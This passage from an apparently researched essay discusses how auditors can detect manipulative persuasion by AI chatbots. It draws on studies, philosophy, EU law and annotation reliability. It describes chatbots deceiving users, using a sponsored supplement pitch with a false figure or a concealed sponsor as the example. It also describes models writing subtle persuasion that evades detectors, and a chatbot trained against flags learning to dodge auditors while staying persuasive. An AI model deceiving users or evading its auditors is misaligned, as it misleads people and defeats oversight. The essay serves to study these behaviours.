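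The label also doesn't record how much logos a reply contains, which seems to be what matters. An annotator who marks only whether logos is present gives the same mark to a reply with one statistic and a reply with twenty-five. The 0-to-2 scale in PersuasionTrace is only slightly better. If most of GPT-5's messages were heavy with reasons, nearly all would have scored 2, and a regression can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. That may be why logos showed no benefit there. The ChatGPT essays about care robots would pose the same problem, since they were nearly all logos.

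To predict impact, an auditor should therefore count claims as well as mark appeals, and have somebody fact-check a sample of the claims. *Persuasion Index* warns that its logos features describe how a text presents its reasoning and don't verify the facts. In the most persuasive combination Hackenburg and colleagues found, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of them (30 per cent) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate, but both kinds of conversation would look like good examples of logos.

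### An experiment on single appeals

To find out whether appeals to guilt persuade, researchers would have to add or remove the appeal and keep everything else the same. For example, they could write two versions of a 200-word message with ten checked claims, one with a sentence that appeals to guilt and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length in its place. They would randomly assign each person one version. They would write similar pairs for fear, credibility and each of the remaining cues. Annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study could confirm that the versions differed only in the intended appeal.

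A guilt trip inserted at a random moment might sound ridiculous, which would make guilt look weaker than it is in practice. A better experiment would let the model converse normally and randomize its reply only when it was about to use guilt. The person would have an equal chance of getting the original reply or the same reply with the guilt replaced by neutral words of equal length. Both groups would then consist of the kind of people the model uses guilt on, at the moment when it would use it. Asking for their opinion immediately afterwards, as PersuasionTrace does, would measure the effect of that one appeal, although repeated questions may themselves make people stick to their answers.

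If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point effect. The simpler design, with eight cues and a common control group, would need some 14,000 people in total. That is expensive, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited three times as many. Researchers could also vary the number of claims separately, from five to ten to twenty, while padding the shorter lists so that every message had the same length. The current evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the amount of text.

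A positive result would not be enough for auditors, who also want to predict how persuasive new models will be. The researchers should use the estimated effects to make these predictions from the new models' transcripts alone, publish them, and then test the models on people. If the predictions are more accurate than a simple guess based on message length and the number of claims, the rhetorical labels would be worth including in forecasts of impact.

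## Can the text alone show that persuasion is manipulative?

An auditor could predict perfectly how many minds a chatbot will change and still not know whether it changes them fairly. Sometimes the chatbot's replies are enough to judge that. More often, the same words could be honest or manipulative, depending on the facts about the product, what the persuader was trying to do, or what the listener understood, so the auditor has to investigate those too.

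### Three versions of the supplement reply

Somnavel is still an invented product, but suppose the following is true of it. In a well-run trial, 57 per cent of the people who took it slept better within two weeks, compared with 40 per cent of those who took a dummy pill. One user in ten felt groggy the next day. Dr Marsh really does recommend it, and the half-price offer really does end tonight. The manufacturer pays both Dr Marsh and the company that runs the chatbot. An open version of the reply would include the awkward facts:

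> Somnavel's maker sponsors this advice and pays the doctor I quote. One user in ten feels groggy the next day. I'd go with Somnavel. Dr Helen Marsh, a sleep specialist, recommends it, and 57 per cent of people who tried it slept better within two weeks, against 40 per cent on a dummy pill. You owe it to your family to be rested and patient with them. The half-price offer ends tonight, so I'd order it now.

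A false version changes 57 to 87. A silent version only omits the opening sentence, so everything in it is true.

Aristotle's appeals don't distinguish the three replies, because each contains ethos (Dr Marsh), logos (the trial figures and the price) and pathos (the family and the deadline). An auditor who counted by sentence might even give the silent version the fewest labels, because admitting to a sponsor can build credibility and so count as ethos. Walton's schemes don't distinguish the replies either, because all three make the same four arguments for buying: from expert opinion, from correlation to cause, from a goal to a means of reaching it, and from good consequences.

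The critical questions are more useful, provided somebody checks the answers.

| Fault | Critical question | What the reply contains | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | Is there really a correlation, and does the expert's view rest on evidence? | An answer, but a false one | The trial report |
| Hidden sponsor | Is the expert honest and unbiased? | Nothing | Payment records, or the chatbot's instructions |
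| Hidden side effect | Would the action also have bad results? | Nothing | The trial's record of side effects |

The false version answers as many questions as the open one, so they would score the same on a measure of coverage. The silent version answers fewer, and a careful reader would notice the gaps. But a chatbot could write the silent version word for word without hiding anything if it had no sponsor and the pill had no side effects.

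Better labelling cannot solve this problem. Suppose 100 chatbots send the silent version and 30 of them are concealing a sponsor. Anyone who judges only the text has to treat all 100 alike. Flagging every reply wrongly accuses 70 chatbots, and flagging none misses 30, so any such judge makes at least 30 mistakes on average.

Auditors usually have more than a single reply to go on. An operator's instruction never to mention the sponsor would settle the case of the silent version. A conversation can also show that a chatbot is at fault without any outside facts, for example if it gives the figure as 57 per cent early on and 87 per cent later, or repeats the plea about the family five times after the user has said no. A transcript can therefore be enough to find fault, but the absence of visible fault is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

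### What each account of manipulation requires

How much else an auditor needs depends on what manipulation is, and the philosophical accounts differ on this.

On some accounts, manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation points out that a strict version, modelled on hypnosis or subliminal advertising, wouldn't count any of Irving's tactics as manipulation, since Tonya can still think about what he says. It wouldn't count any of the three Somnavel replies either. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a looser and more influential account, defining online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. The silent Somnavel reply could qualify, because the user doesn't know that a sponsor is behind the advice.

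On this view, though, the manipulation succeeds only if the influence stays hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that whether the persuader has manipulated someone then depends on how alert the listener is. If two people receive the silent version and one of them guesses that somebody is paying for it, the chatbot has manipulated only the other. An auditor would have to interview both users to find out. Klenk also thinks manipulation can be entirely open. In one example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

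On the trickery accounts, manipulation involves a faulty mental state, which need not be a false belief. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, as the encyclopedia describes it, attention is faulty if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. The false version of the reply clearly induces a faulty belief, but only the trial report shows that. Whether the line about the family induces faulty guilt depends on the user's home life. Guilt may suit someone who has been shouting at their children because they are tired, but not someone who lives happily with a patient spouse.

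Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the mental state has to be faulty in fact or only in the persuader's opinion. The difference matters for chatbots because language models sometimes produce false figures that nobody intended. If 87 per cent was such an error, the false version would be manipulative by the first standard but perhaps not by the second. An auditor could ask the same model, in a neutral conversation, what the trial found. If it reliably answers 57, ignorance probably doesn't explain the 87 in its sales pitch.

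Klenk's own account concerns the persuader's priorities. A persuader manipulates if they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but later preferred "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

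By this standard, even the open version might be manipulative. If the chatbot would have recommended Somnavel just as strongly after a failed trial, it included the true figures only because they helped. One transcript can't show what the chatbot would have written otherwise, but an auditor can rerun the conversation with different facts, such as a trial that found no benefit or a product with a serious defect, and see whether the advice changes. Training records may also matter. For example, Cheng and You's reward for moving a listener's opinion is the same whether the reasons that move it are good or bad.

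Klenk doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition. On Klenk's account, parents manipulate a small child when they choose whatever gets the child to do something, without trying to show the child why. Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. An auditor who found indifference would therefore still have to explain why it was objectionable.

Text is most informative if manipulation is a form of pressure. In an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient agrees without being convinced. Nagging, sulking and threats to withdraw friendship are mostly visible in a transcript, but how much pressure they put on someone is less visible. "I'd be disappointed" puts little pressure on someone using a chatbot for the first time, but perhaps a lot on someone who talks to a companion app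 every night.

Some philosophers have given up on a single definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, including exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency and departing from what people would expect in the situation. No particular set of features is necessary, and there is no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. An auditor could follow this advice by reporting that the silent version conceals a payment, rather than that it is "manipulative". Concealment is easier to establish and to correct.

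### Honest feelings and misleading figures

Pathos does not indicate manipulation, nor does logos indicate honesty. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) makes a related assumption, linking manipulation to fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion to slow, deliberate thinking.

Aristotle seems to have argued both for and against appeals to emotion. He objected to rival handbooks of rhetoric because a jury's pity or anger has nothing to do with the facts of the case, and he approved of courts that forbid speakers to stray from the subject. Yet the second book of the *Rhetoric* discusses at length the emotions that change people's judgements, and treats each as a response to how a situation appears. Anger responds to an apparent slight, fear to an expected harm, and pity to suffering that seems undeserved. Scholars still argue about how to reconcile the two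 passages. One plausible reading is that he objected to emotion that distracts from the question, and accepted emotion that an account of the facts produces. On this reading, a speaker who wants pity for a defendant has to show that the misfortune was undeserved, and an opponent can dispute that claim.

Walton reached a similar position in his 1992 book *The Place of Emotion in Argument*. He held that appeals to pity, fear and popular feeling are not fallacious in themselves and can belong in a discussion, but he thought they needed scrutiny because a strong emotional impact can hide a weak or irrelevant argument. In his view, the auditor has to ask what the conversation is meant to settle. A photograph of a hungry child is relevant to whether someone should give to a famine appeal, but has little bearing on which charity spends its money best.

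The same test gives two results for the Somnavel line. The user's duty to their family is a reason to do something about their sleep, but not a reason to think that Somnavel works, or that it works better than going to bed earlier. An annotator would mark the appeal as "pathos" whichever conclusion it supported. To judge whether it was fair, they would have to work out which conclusion that was, and the reply doesn't make this clear.

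Ordinary moral argument often depends on feeling. The encyclopedia's example is the Golden Rule, which people apply by imagining that someone does to them what they plan to do to others. If every appeal to feeling were manipulative, parents could hardly teach children to be kind without manipulating them.

Logos can mislead even when every figure is true. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The chatbot's open version could have reported the same result less persuasively by saying that 43 per cent of users did not sleep better. Defenders of such framing argue that a doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses the chance to bump a rival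 for a job out of the door. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse doing it on purpose. A transcript shows which frame the chatbot used, but seldom why. Selective evidence is also a form of logos, as in the explanations for wrong answers that Ajwani and colleagues collected.

### Steering people to right and wrong answers

In a quiz, unlike most conversations, researchers know the right answer, so they can compare honest and dishonest steering by the same persuader. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment. This is the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, under a later title.

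The 888 quiz-takers each answered ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz-takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

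| Quiz-takers' situation | Correct answers (%) | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2 | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4 | +12.2 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0 | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1 | −15.1 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4 | −7.8 |

People who started at 70 per cent accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, as the researchers acknowledge, so Claude's larger effect in the wrong direction doesn't show that it is easier to persuade people of falsehoods than of truths. By a rough calculation, Claude's honest advice removed about 41 per cent of the errors people made alone, while its dishonest advice removed about 22 per cent of their correct answers. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3's honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and its dishonest advice lowered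 it by 17.5.

The researchers also analysed the language. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and the human persuaders about 14, and Claude's words were longer and harder. People followed Claude more often than the human persuaders, by roughly 8 points, and "maximisers" such as "completely" statistically accounted for about 1.5 of those points. The emotional tone of the messages did not explain the lead. Claude used fewer hedging words such as "maybe", but this made no detectable difference.

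All these comparisons are between models and people. An auditor of text needs to compare Claude's language when it argued for right answers with its language when it argued for wrong ones, which the main analysis does not do. Researchers could use the chats to make this comparison by hiding the correct answers and asking annotators to guess whether the persuader had been told to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They could use obscure questions so that nobody could rely on general knowledge. If the annotators did no better than chance, the wording would contain no usable sign of the deception.

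The quiz-takers grew less willing to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 points with each question, but showed no clear fall in their willingness to follow its right advice. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These people then followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same gap didn't appear with human persuaders, which suggests that they weren't simply more sceptical to begin with. They probably trusted Claude less because they had caught it being wrong about something they knew. To do that, they had to check its argument against the facts, which a reader who didn't know the answer couldn't have done.

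In this experiment, "truthful" means that Claude argued for the correct answer, not that everything it wrote was true. It could have invented a historian to support a correct date. The 12.2-point gain shows that people ended up better informed about the quiz questions, but not whether Claude persuaded them rationally.

### A taxonomy of mechanisms and a planned dataset

The DeepMind work on manipulative cues grew out of an earlier attempt to classify how AI persuades people. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) thought that existing safeguards focused too much on the outcomes of persuasion and too little on the process. They mapped the mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion, such as building rapport, personalizing messages and deceiving people, and linked these mechanisms to features of models.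 A developer could then change the features without waiting for someone to be harmed.

Under their definition, manipulative output must misrepresent information or exploit mental shortcuts. It must also be likely to influence people in ways likely to damage the independence or quality of their decision-making.

An auditor can establish very little of this definition from the text alone. Identifying misrepresentation requires comparing the text with the facts. Showing that influence and damage are "likely" requires evidence about how people respond, although not proof that a particular user gave in. By "mechanism", El-Sayed and colleagues mean a psychological process, such as the trust that a compliment in a transcript may produce in the reader. They also warn that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice. An auditor who sampled single replies could find each one harmless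 and miss the change over several weeks.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence about exercise but also shames a client about their body. A single label for the whole conversation would be wrong about part of what the coach did. They also point out that rational persuasion can cause harm, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

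Kong's dissertation project would test whether language models can tell rational persuasion from manipulation. It would list techniques of each kind and collect roughly 1,000 rationally persuasive comments and 1,000 manipulative ones from ChangeMyView. The research team would label the comments itself, after training sessions and a pilot, because the judgements are difficult. Kong found no existing dataset with these two labels, and as of December 2026 the planned one does not seem to have appeared.

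Such a dataset would be useful for training annotators and catching blatant cases. But forum comments seldom include proof of their claims, so annotators could easily label a fluent paragraph with an invented statistic as rational. A model trained on those labels would learn to recognise comments that look rational, whether or not their claims are true. Kong also suggests asking whether a comment would engage fast or slow thinking. An annotator using that test might label Dr Marsh's recommendation manipulative, because trusting an expert is a common mental shortcut, though often a sensible one.

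Other datasets supply some of the missing context. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes ManiTweet in a survey table. This dataset pairs about 3,600 tweets with the news articles they refer to, so an annotator can check whether a tweet distorts its article instead of judging from the tone. The equivalent for Somnavel would be a file with the trial report, the list of side effects and the sponsorship contract.

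### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative language only when the practice it is part of meets every condition in the relevant part of Article 5. The table lists these conditions and the evidence an investigator would probably need.

| Condition in Article 5 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Transcripts, the facts behind them, and the instructions or design decisions that produced them |
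| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Company documents for the objective, or tests of users' understanding for the effect |
| As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A comparison with similar people who did not use the system |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Financial or medical records, or a well-founded estimate of the risk |

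Transcripts help most with the first condition, but they can't always settle it. If the false version's 87 per cent came from an instruction to exaggerate, the deception was purposeful. That is much harder to argue if the model produced the number by mistake, but the user would read the same sentence in either case. The last condition would probably exclude most sales of Somnavel anyway, because wasting a little money on a weak sleeping aid is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to replace a prescribed heart medicine with it could cause significant harm.

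The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for different evidence because it addresses influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. A developer therefore has to estimate what a model could do across many users, even if no victim has come forward. Relevant evidence would include experiments with people, tests of how often the model manipulates, and information about how many people will use it. One bad transcript would show that a failure is possible, but it would show very little about the scale of the problem.

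Akbulut and colleagues observe that both texts define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes rather than by process harm. If a chatbot sent guilt trips to a million people and they all ignored them, it would do badly on a measure of propensity but probably would not breach Article 5, because nobody would have made a different decision. An auditor who reports "manipulation" should therefore state which standard they applied.

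### When a change of mind counts for nothing

Lawyers face a similar problem in court, where a speech can win over a jury without being a good argument. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect on the audience, from persuasiveness, a quality of the argument. An argument is persuasive in Sarra's sense if it withstands rational objections in its context. It may still fail to persuade an audience that is prejudiced or isn't interested in reasons. Sarra's standard examples of trying to persuade by whatever means work are marketing and propaganda.

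The distinction also gives people grounds to criticise a successful speech. Sarra considers an audience's choice arbitrary if one side's case has answered every objection and the audience accepts the other side's without testing it the same way. Some legal sceptics reject this, holding that a legal interpretation prevails only because somebody has the power to impose it. An auditor who agreed with them could judge a speech only by its effect.

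We can't fully judge persuasiveness in this sense from the text alone either. An opponent who had only the false version of the Somnavel reply would struggle to refute it, but could easily do so with the trial report. Henselmans and colleagues came close to measuring this kind of persuasiveness when they scored moral defences, but for factual claims the questioner needs access to evidence, as opposing lawyers do.

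Benchmarks that measure effects have the same weakness. The Subjective Opinion test divides a persuadee's change of stance by the largest change that was still possible. If support for a claim rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, the score is 30/60, or 0.5, whether the model cited real research or made it up. Dementaviciute and colleagues call the test rational persuasion because of the task it sets, but that task doesn't ensure that the model's messages are honest. In the experiment on 707 political issues, telling models to argue with information made some of them less accurate.

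A test result is more informative when the researchers know the correct answer. In False Claim, persuasion succeeds only when the persuadee gives an answer that the researchers know is false. MakeMePay's score is harder to interpret. The simulated mark might hand over $20 because the con artist invented a sick child or because it asked politely, and both donations add the same amount to the score. To tell them apart, someone has to read the conversation alongside the scenario's facts. That is much easier in a benchmark than in real life, because the designers wrote the scenario and can specify in advance whether there is a child.

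## Can people and models apply the labels reliably?

Two auditors with the same trial report and sponsorship contract may still label the chatbot's sentences differently. If that happens often, the result of an audit depends on who did the labelling. A developer accused of using guilt could then reasonably ask for a second opinion, which might be more favourable.

The simplest check is to count how often two annotators agree, but this can overstate reliability because most replies contain nothing to label. If 5 per cent of replies appeal to guilt, an annotator who never marks anything will still agree with a perfect annotator 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa or the F1 score instead.

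### Cohen's kappa and the F1 score

Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people check 100 replies for appeals to guilt, and each marks 10. They both mark the same 6 replies, and they both leave 86 unmarked, so they agree on 92. Two people who each marked 10 replies at random would agree on about 82 per cent, because they would both mark a reply 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it unmarked 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

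κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. A high kappa shows that annotators apply the same rule, but the rule may be a bad one. Two people trained to mark every mention of an expert as a fallacy could reach a kappa of 1.

The F1 score compares a labeller with an answer key, which usually consists of human labels. Suppose the key lists 10 replies that appeal to guilt, and an LLM judge flags 12 replies, 8 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 8/12, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the real cases that it finds, is 8/10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

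F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

F1 ignores the replies that both the judge and the answer key leave unmarked, so a judge that flags nothing gets no credit. But flagging everything can score quite well if what the judge is looking for is common. When half the replies are positive cases, flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

### Ethos and pathos

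The best evidence on Aristotle's appeals comes from PolarIs, a collection of 15,588 sentences from Reddit and X on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Annotators labelled each sentence by whether it supported someone's credibility, attacked it or did neither, and by whether it tried to arouse positive feelings, negative feelings or none. *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations of Social Media* (Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, of 0.78 for ethos and 0.53 for pathos. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the finished collection, they agreed on roughly 92 per cent of sentences for ethos and 78 per cent for pathos.

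Pathos is probably harder to label because, under the guidelines, it includes attempts to make the reader feel something but not sentences that only express the writer's feelings. An annotator has to guess which of these "I'm worried about how little you sleep" is.

Gajewska and colleagues then tested two kinds of automatic labeller. RoBERTa, the small model that Ji and colleagues also used, scored an F1 of 0.91 for ethos and 0.88 for pathos after training on part of PolarIs. Google's Gemini 2.5, which was given instructions but not trained on PolarIs, scored 0.78 and 0.64. Both did much worse on a second collection, EU DisinfoTest. RoBERTa scored 0.64 for ethos and 0.54 for pathos, and Gemini scored 0.57 and 0.51.

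The researchers mainly blame a difference in definitions. PolarIs counts attacks on other people's credibility as ethos, whereas EU DisinfoTest counts a writer's efforts to sound authoritative, for example by quoting the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the euro. An auditor faces the same choice with Dr Marsh. A labeller that has learned one definition well will make systematic mistakes under the other, so a high published F1 doesn't guarantee accurate labels in an audit that uses its own definitions.

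Human agreement can also be lower on new texts. When two experts applied the PolarIs guidelines to 100 new texts, they agreed on 71 per cent for ethos and 69 per cent for pathos, with kappas of 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers note that some labels were rare in this small sample, which can lower kappa. Even so, an auditor should measure agreement on chatbot replies rather than assume the 0.78 applies to them.

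Some disagreement arises because annotators understand the same sentence differently, and training won't remove it. Those 100 texts were a random sample from a collection of Reddit sentences and readers' restatements of them, with about five restatements for each sentence. One sentence described a holiday as a celebration of "the lack of racism in so many white people". One reader repeated the point neutrally, while another called it a bizarre claim. When the researchers labelled all the restatements automatically, about 74 per cent kept the original's ethos label and 70 per cent its pathos label. Labelling errors must account for some of the mismatches, but sentences with a marked appeal also produced more varied restatements than neutral ones.

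### Argumentation schemes

Much less is known about how reliably people identify Walton's schemes. In 2011, Vanessa Feng and Graeme Hirst made the first attempt to classify the schemes automatically. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) lists that work among several projects whose annotations had unknown reliability. A classifier's score is hard to interpret if nobody knows how often people agree on the labels it is scored against.

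Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite a 2021 attempt in which BERT, an early language model, chose the right scheme out of seven 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing. In their own work, two human annotators filled in the templates for 60 political arguments that other researchers had already labelled. They discarded 9 because they could not see how the argument fitted the scheme.

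Two annotators agreed more closely, at 0.65, on the narrower task of judging whether the answer to a critical question could make an argument less acceptable. One auditor may call the half-price offer practical reasoning and another an argument from consequences, but both would ask whether buying tonight has drawbacks. An audit could therefore avoid part of the problem by giving more weight to agreement on which important questions a reply leaves unanswered, which is what the developer needs to know, than to agreement on the scheme's name.

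### Fallacies and persuasion techniques

ArgBench, a collection of 46 tests by Ajjour and colleagues, allows a rough comparison of schemes with fallacies. They gave eleven models instructions, sometimes with a few examples. On the five tests of reasoning about arguments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest average F1, 0.56, and the best open model, Llama 3.3, averaged 0.53. The table gives the best result for each test among the three open models that the researchers analysed in detail. It also includes Gemini's results on PolarIs and the best result from *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, which used parliamentary debates and Telegram posts.

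| Material | What the model had to do | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit arguments | Decide whether an argument attacks the person | 0.87 |
| PolarIs, ethos | Choose one of three labels | 0.78 |
| PolarIs, pathos | Choose one of three labels | 0.64 |
| LOGIC | Choose one of 13 fallacies for a short example | 0.51 |
| Bulgarian parliamentary debates | Mark which of six groups of techniques a sentence uses | 0.40 |
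| Arguments with labelled schemes | Choose one of seven labels | about 0.33 |
| American election debates | Find the fallacious passages and choose among seven types | 0.13 |

The scores come from different material and are averaged in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that models do well when they answer one yes-or-no question and badly when they choose from a long list of labels, especially if they also have to find the relevant passage. The election-debate scoring is unusually strict because a passage counts only if the model marks exactly the same words as the annotators. An auditor who wants to know whether a reply contains a false dilemma doesn't need that precision.

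Some of the models' apparent errors may come from faults in the answer key. One example in LOGIC argues that there must be objective rights and wrongs, since otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The key labels this an appeal to emotion. A model called it a false dilemma because the argument leaves out every other theory of morality, and Ajjour and colleagues counted that answer as wrong. Many readers would accept either label, which is why MAFALDA allows more than one.

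Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help. Qwen3-32B reached its length limit before answering in 78 per cent of the argument-reasoning cases. In one, a student demanded a top grade because he had studied during his grandmother's funeral and turned down a heart transplant. The model considered the correct label, "appeal to emotion", but then went through the other fallacies until it reached the limit. The researchers replaced missing answers with random labels, so the score partly reflects the length limit.

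Distraction was among the hardest techniques to label in the Slavic results. When asked about one group of techniques at a time, the models did best on attacks on reputation (F1 up to 0.56) and manipulative wording (up to 0.50), which a single insult or loaded word can give away. Their F1 on distraction never exceeded 0.28. The human annotators also had trouble with it, because recognising a red herring requires remembering the original question, and recognising a straw man requires remembering what the opponent really argued. In an audit of the supplement chatbot, auditors would need the distraction labels to mark replies that change the subject when the user asks about the 87 per cent.

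All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But people would still disagree about the right label, which limits how much a higher score against human labels would prove.

### Overt and subtle persuasion

Those tests mostly used text written by people, but an auditor of chatbots has to recognise persuasion written by a model. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) took persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and Reddit discussions. They had four models paraphrase each passage, rewrite it more forcefully, rewrite it more subtly, or write a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four models then classified each text as persuasive or not.

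On the English texts, paraphrasing made almost no difference to average F1. Compared with the human originals, average F1 was about 5 per cent higher for the forceful versions, about 10 per cent higher for the newly written texts and about 20 per cent lower for the subtle versions. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 fell the most, from 0.74 on the original news passages to 0.40 on the subtle versions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.76 to 0.65.

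Gemini's result is less impressive than it looks because half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.67. On the Reddit material, none of the four detectors scored meaningfully above 0.67, even on the human originals, so those scores give no evidence that the detectors could tell persuasive texts from the others.

A subtle rewrite might also be harder to detect because it contains less persuasion. To check, the researchers had two annotators read a sample of 400 generated texts, and both accepted nearly 98 per cent on the persuasion criteria. This suggests the subtle versions still contained persuasion, but nobody measured whether they changed readers' minds. Missing them is less serious if they are much less effective.

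This result gives developers reason to be cautious about training a chatbot to avoid an auditor's labels. When prompted for subtle versions whose persuasion was "harder to detect", ordinary models produced them without special training. A chatbot rewarded for receiving fewer flags might learn to do the same, and its cue count would then fall even if it remained just as persuasive.

### What sways human auditors

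An auditor may also be worse at judging a text when it is emotional. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had four models make 200 short fallacious arguments from LOGIC more emotional while keeping the reasoning the same. The models produced 800 new versions by adding a personal story or vivid image, or by swapping in loaded words. For instance, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist". Three crowd workers labeled each argument as one of five fallacies or "none".

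Their F1 fell from 0.56 on the originals to an average of about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. They recognised about 91 per cent of the originals as fallacious in some way, but only about 86 per cent of the emotional versions. Loaded words lowered their performance about as much as an added story did, although they changed the text far less. The emotion made the fallacies harder to identify, but it made the arguments only very slightly more convincing.

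Part of the drop may have come from the rewriting. In a preliminary test, which included some weaker models, the rewritten version kept the original fallacy in 89 per cent of cases, so some of the later arguments may no longer have matched their labels. The study also included no sound arguments, so it couldn't test whether emotion makes people more likely to call a good argument fallacious. The workers disagreed a great deal, with kappas for the fallacy labels ranging from 0.01 to 0.59, even though these were simple teaching examples and all the workers had completed some higher education.

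Being told who wrote a text can also distort people's judgement of its logic. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. They told each participant that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or said nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI help.

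| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None stated | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The stated author made no such difference to the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. The human label therefore made people overlook bad reasoning rather than making them more generous in general. People also spent about three minutes less on the task when the label was "human" or "human with AI assistance", which fits the researchers' explanation that they relied on the label and examined the arguments less closely.

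This bias matters little when an auditor labels only chatbot replies, since people judged "AI" comments almost as strictly as unlabelled ones. It matters more when an audit compares a chatbot with human salespeople or canvassers, because annotators who know which messages are human may excuse the fallacies in them and make the chatbot look worse by comparison. Hiding each message's author from the annotators is an easy precaution.

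GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and the stated author hardly affected their ratings. This is an advantage over human annotators, but the models differed in how well they separated sound comments from fallacious ones. Gemini rated the sound comments 1.24 points higher, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. An audit's conclusion could therefore depend on which model rates the comments.

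People were also relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Advertisements for supplements often suggest that a product is safe because it is natural, so an auditor in that field should have people check at least some of the replies that a model has passed.

### Judges that give way to bad arguments

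Nahar and colleagues' models had only to rate an argument. A judge can fail more seriously if the argument persuades it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a test called LoFa to measure this. They first asked a model a factual question and continued only if it answered correctly. They then stated a false answer without any argument and dropped the question if the model accepted it. Finally, they presented up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer, asking the question again after each one. An argument might claim, for example, that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. (The correct answer is oxygen.)

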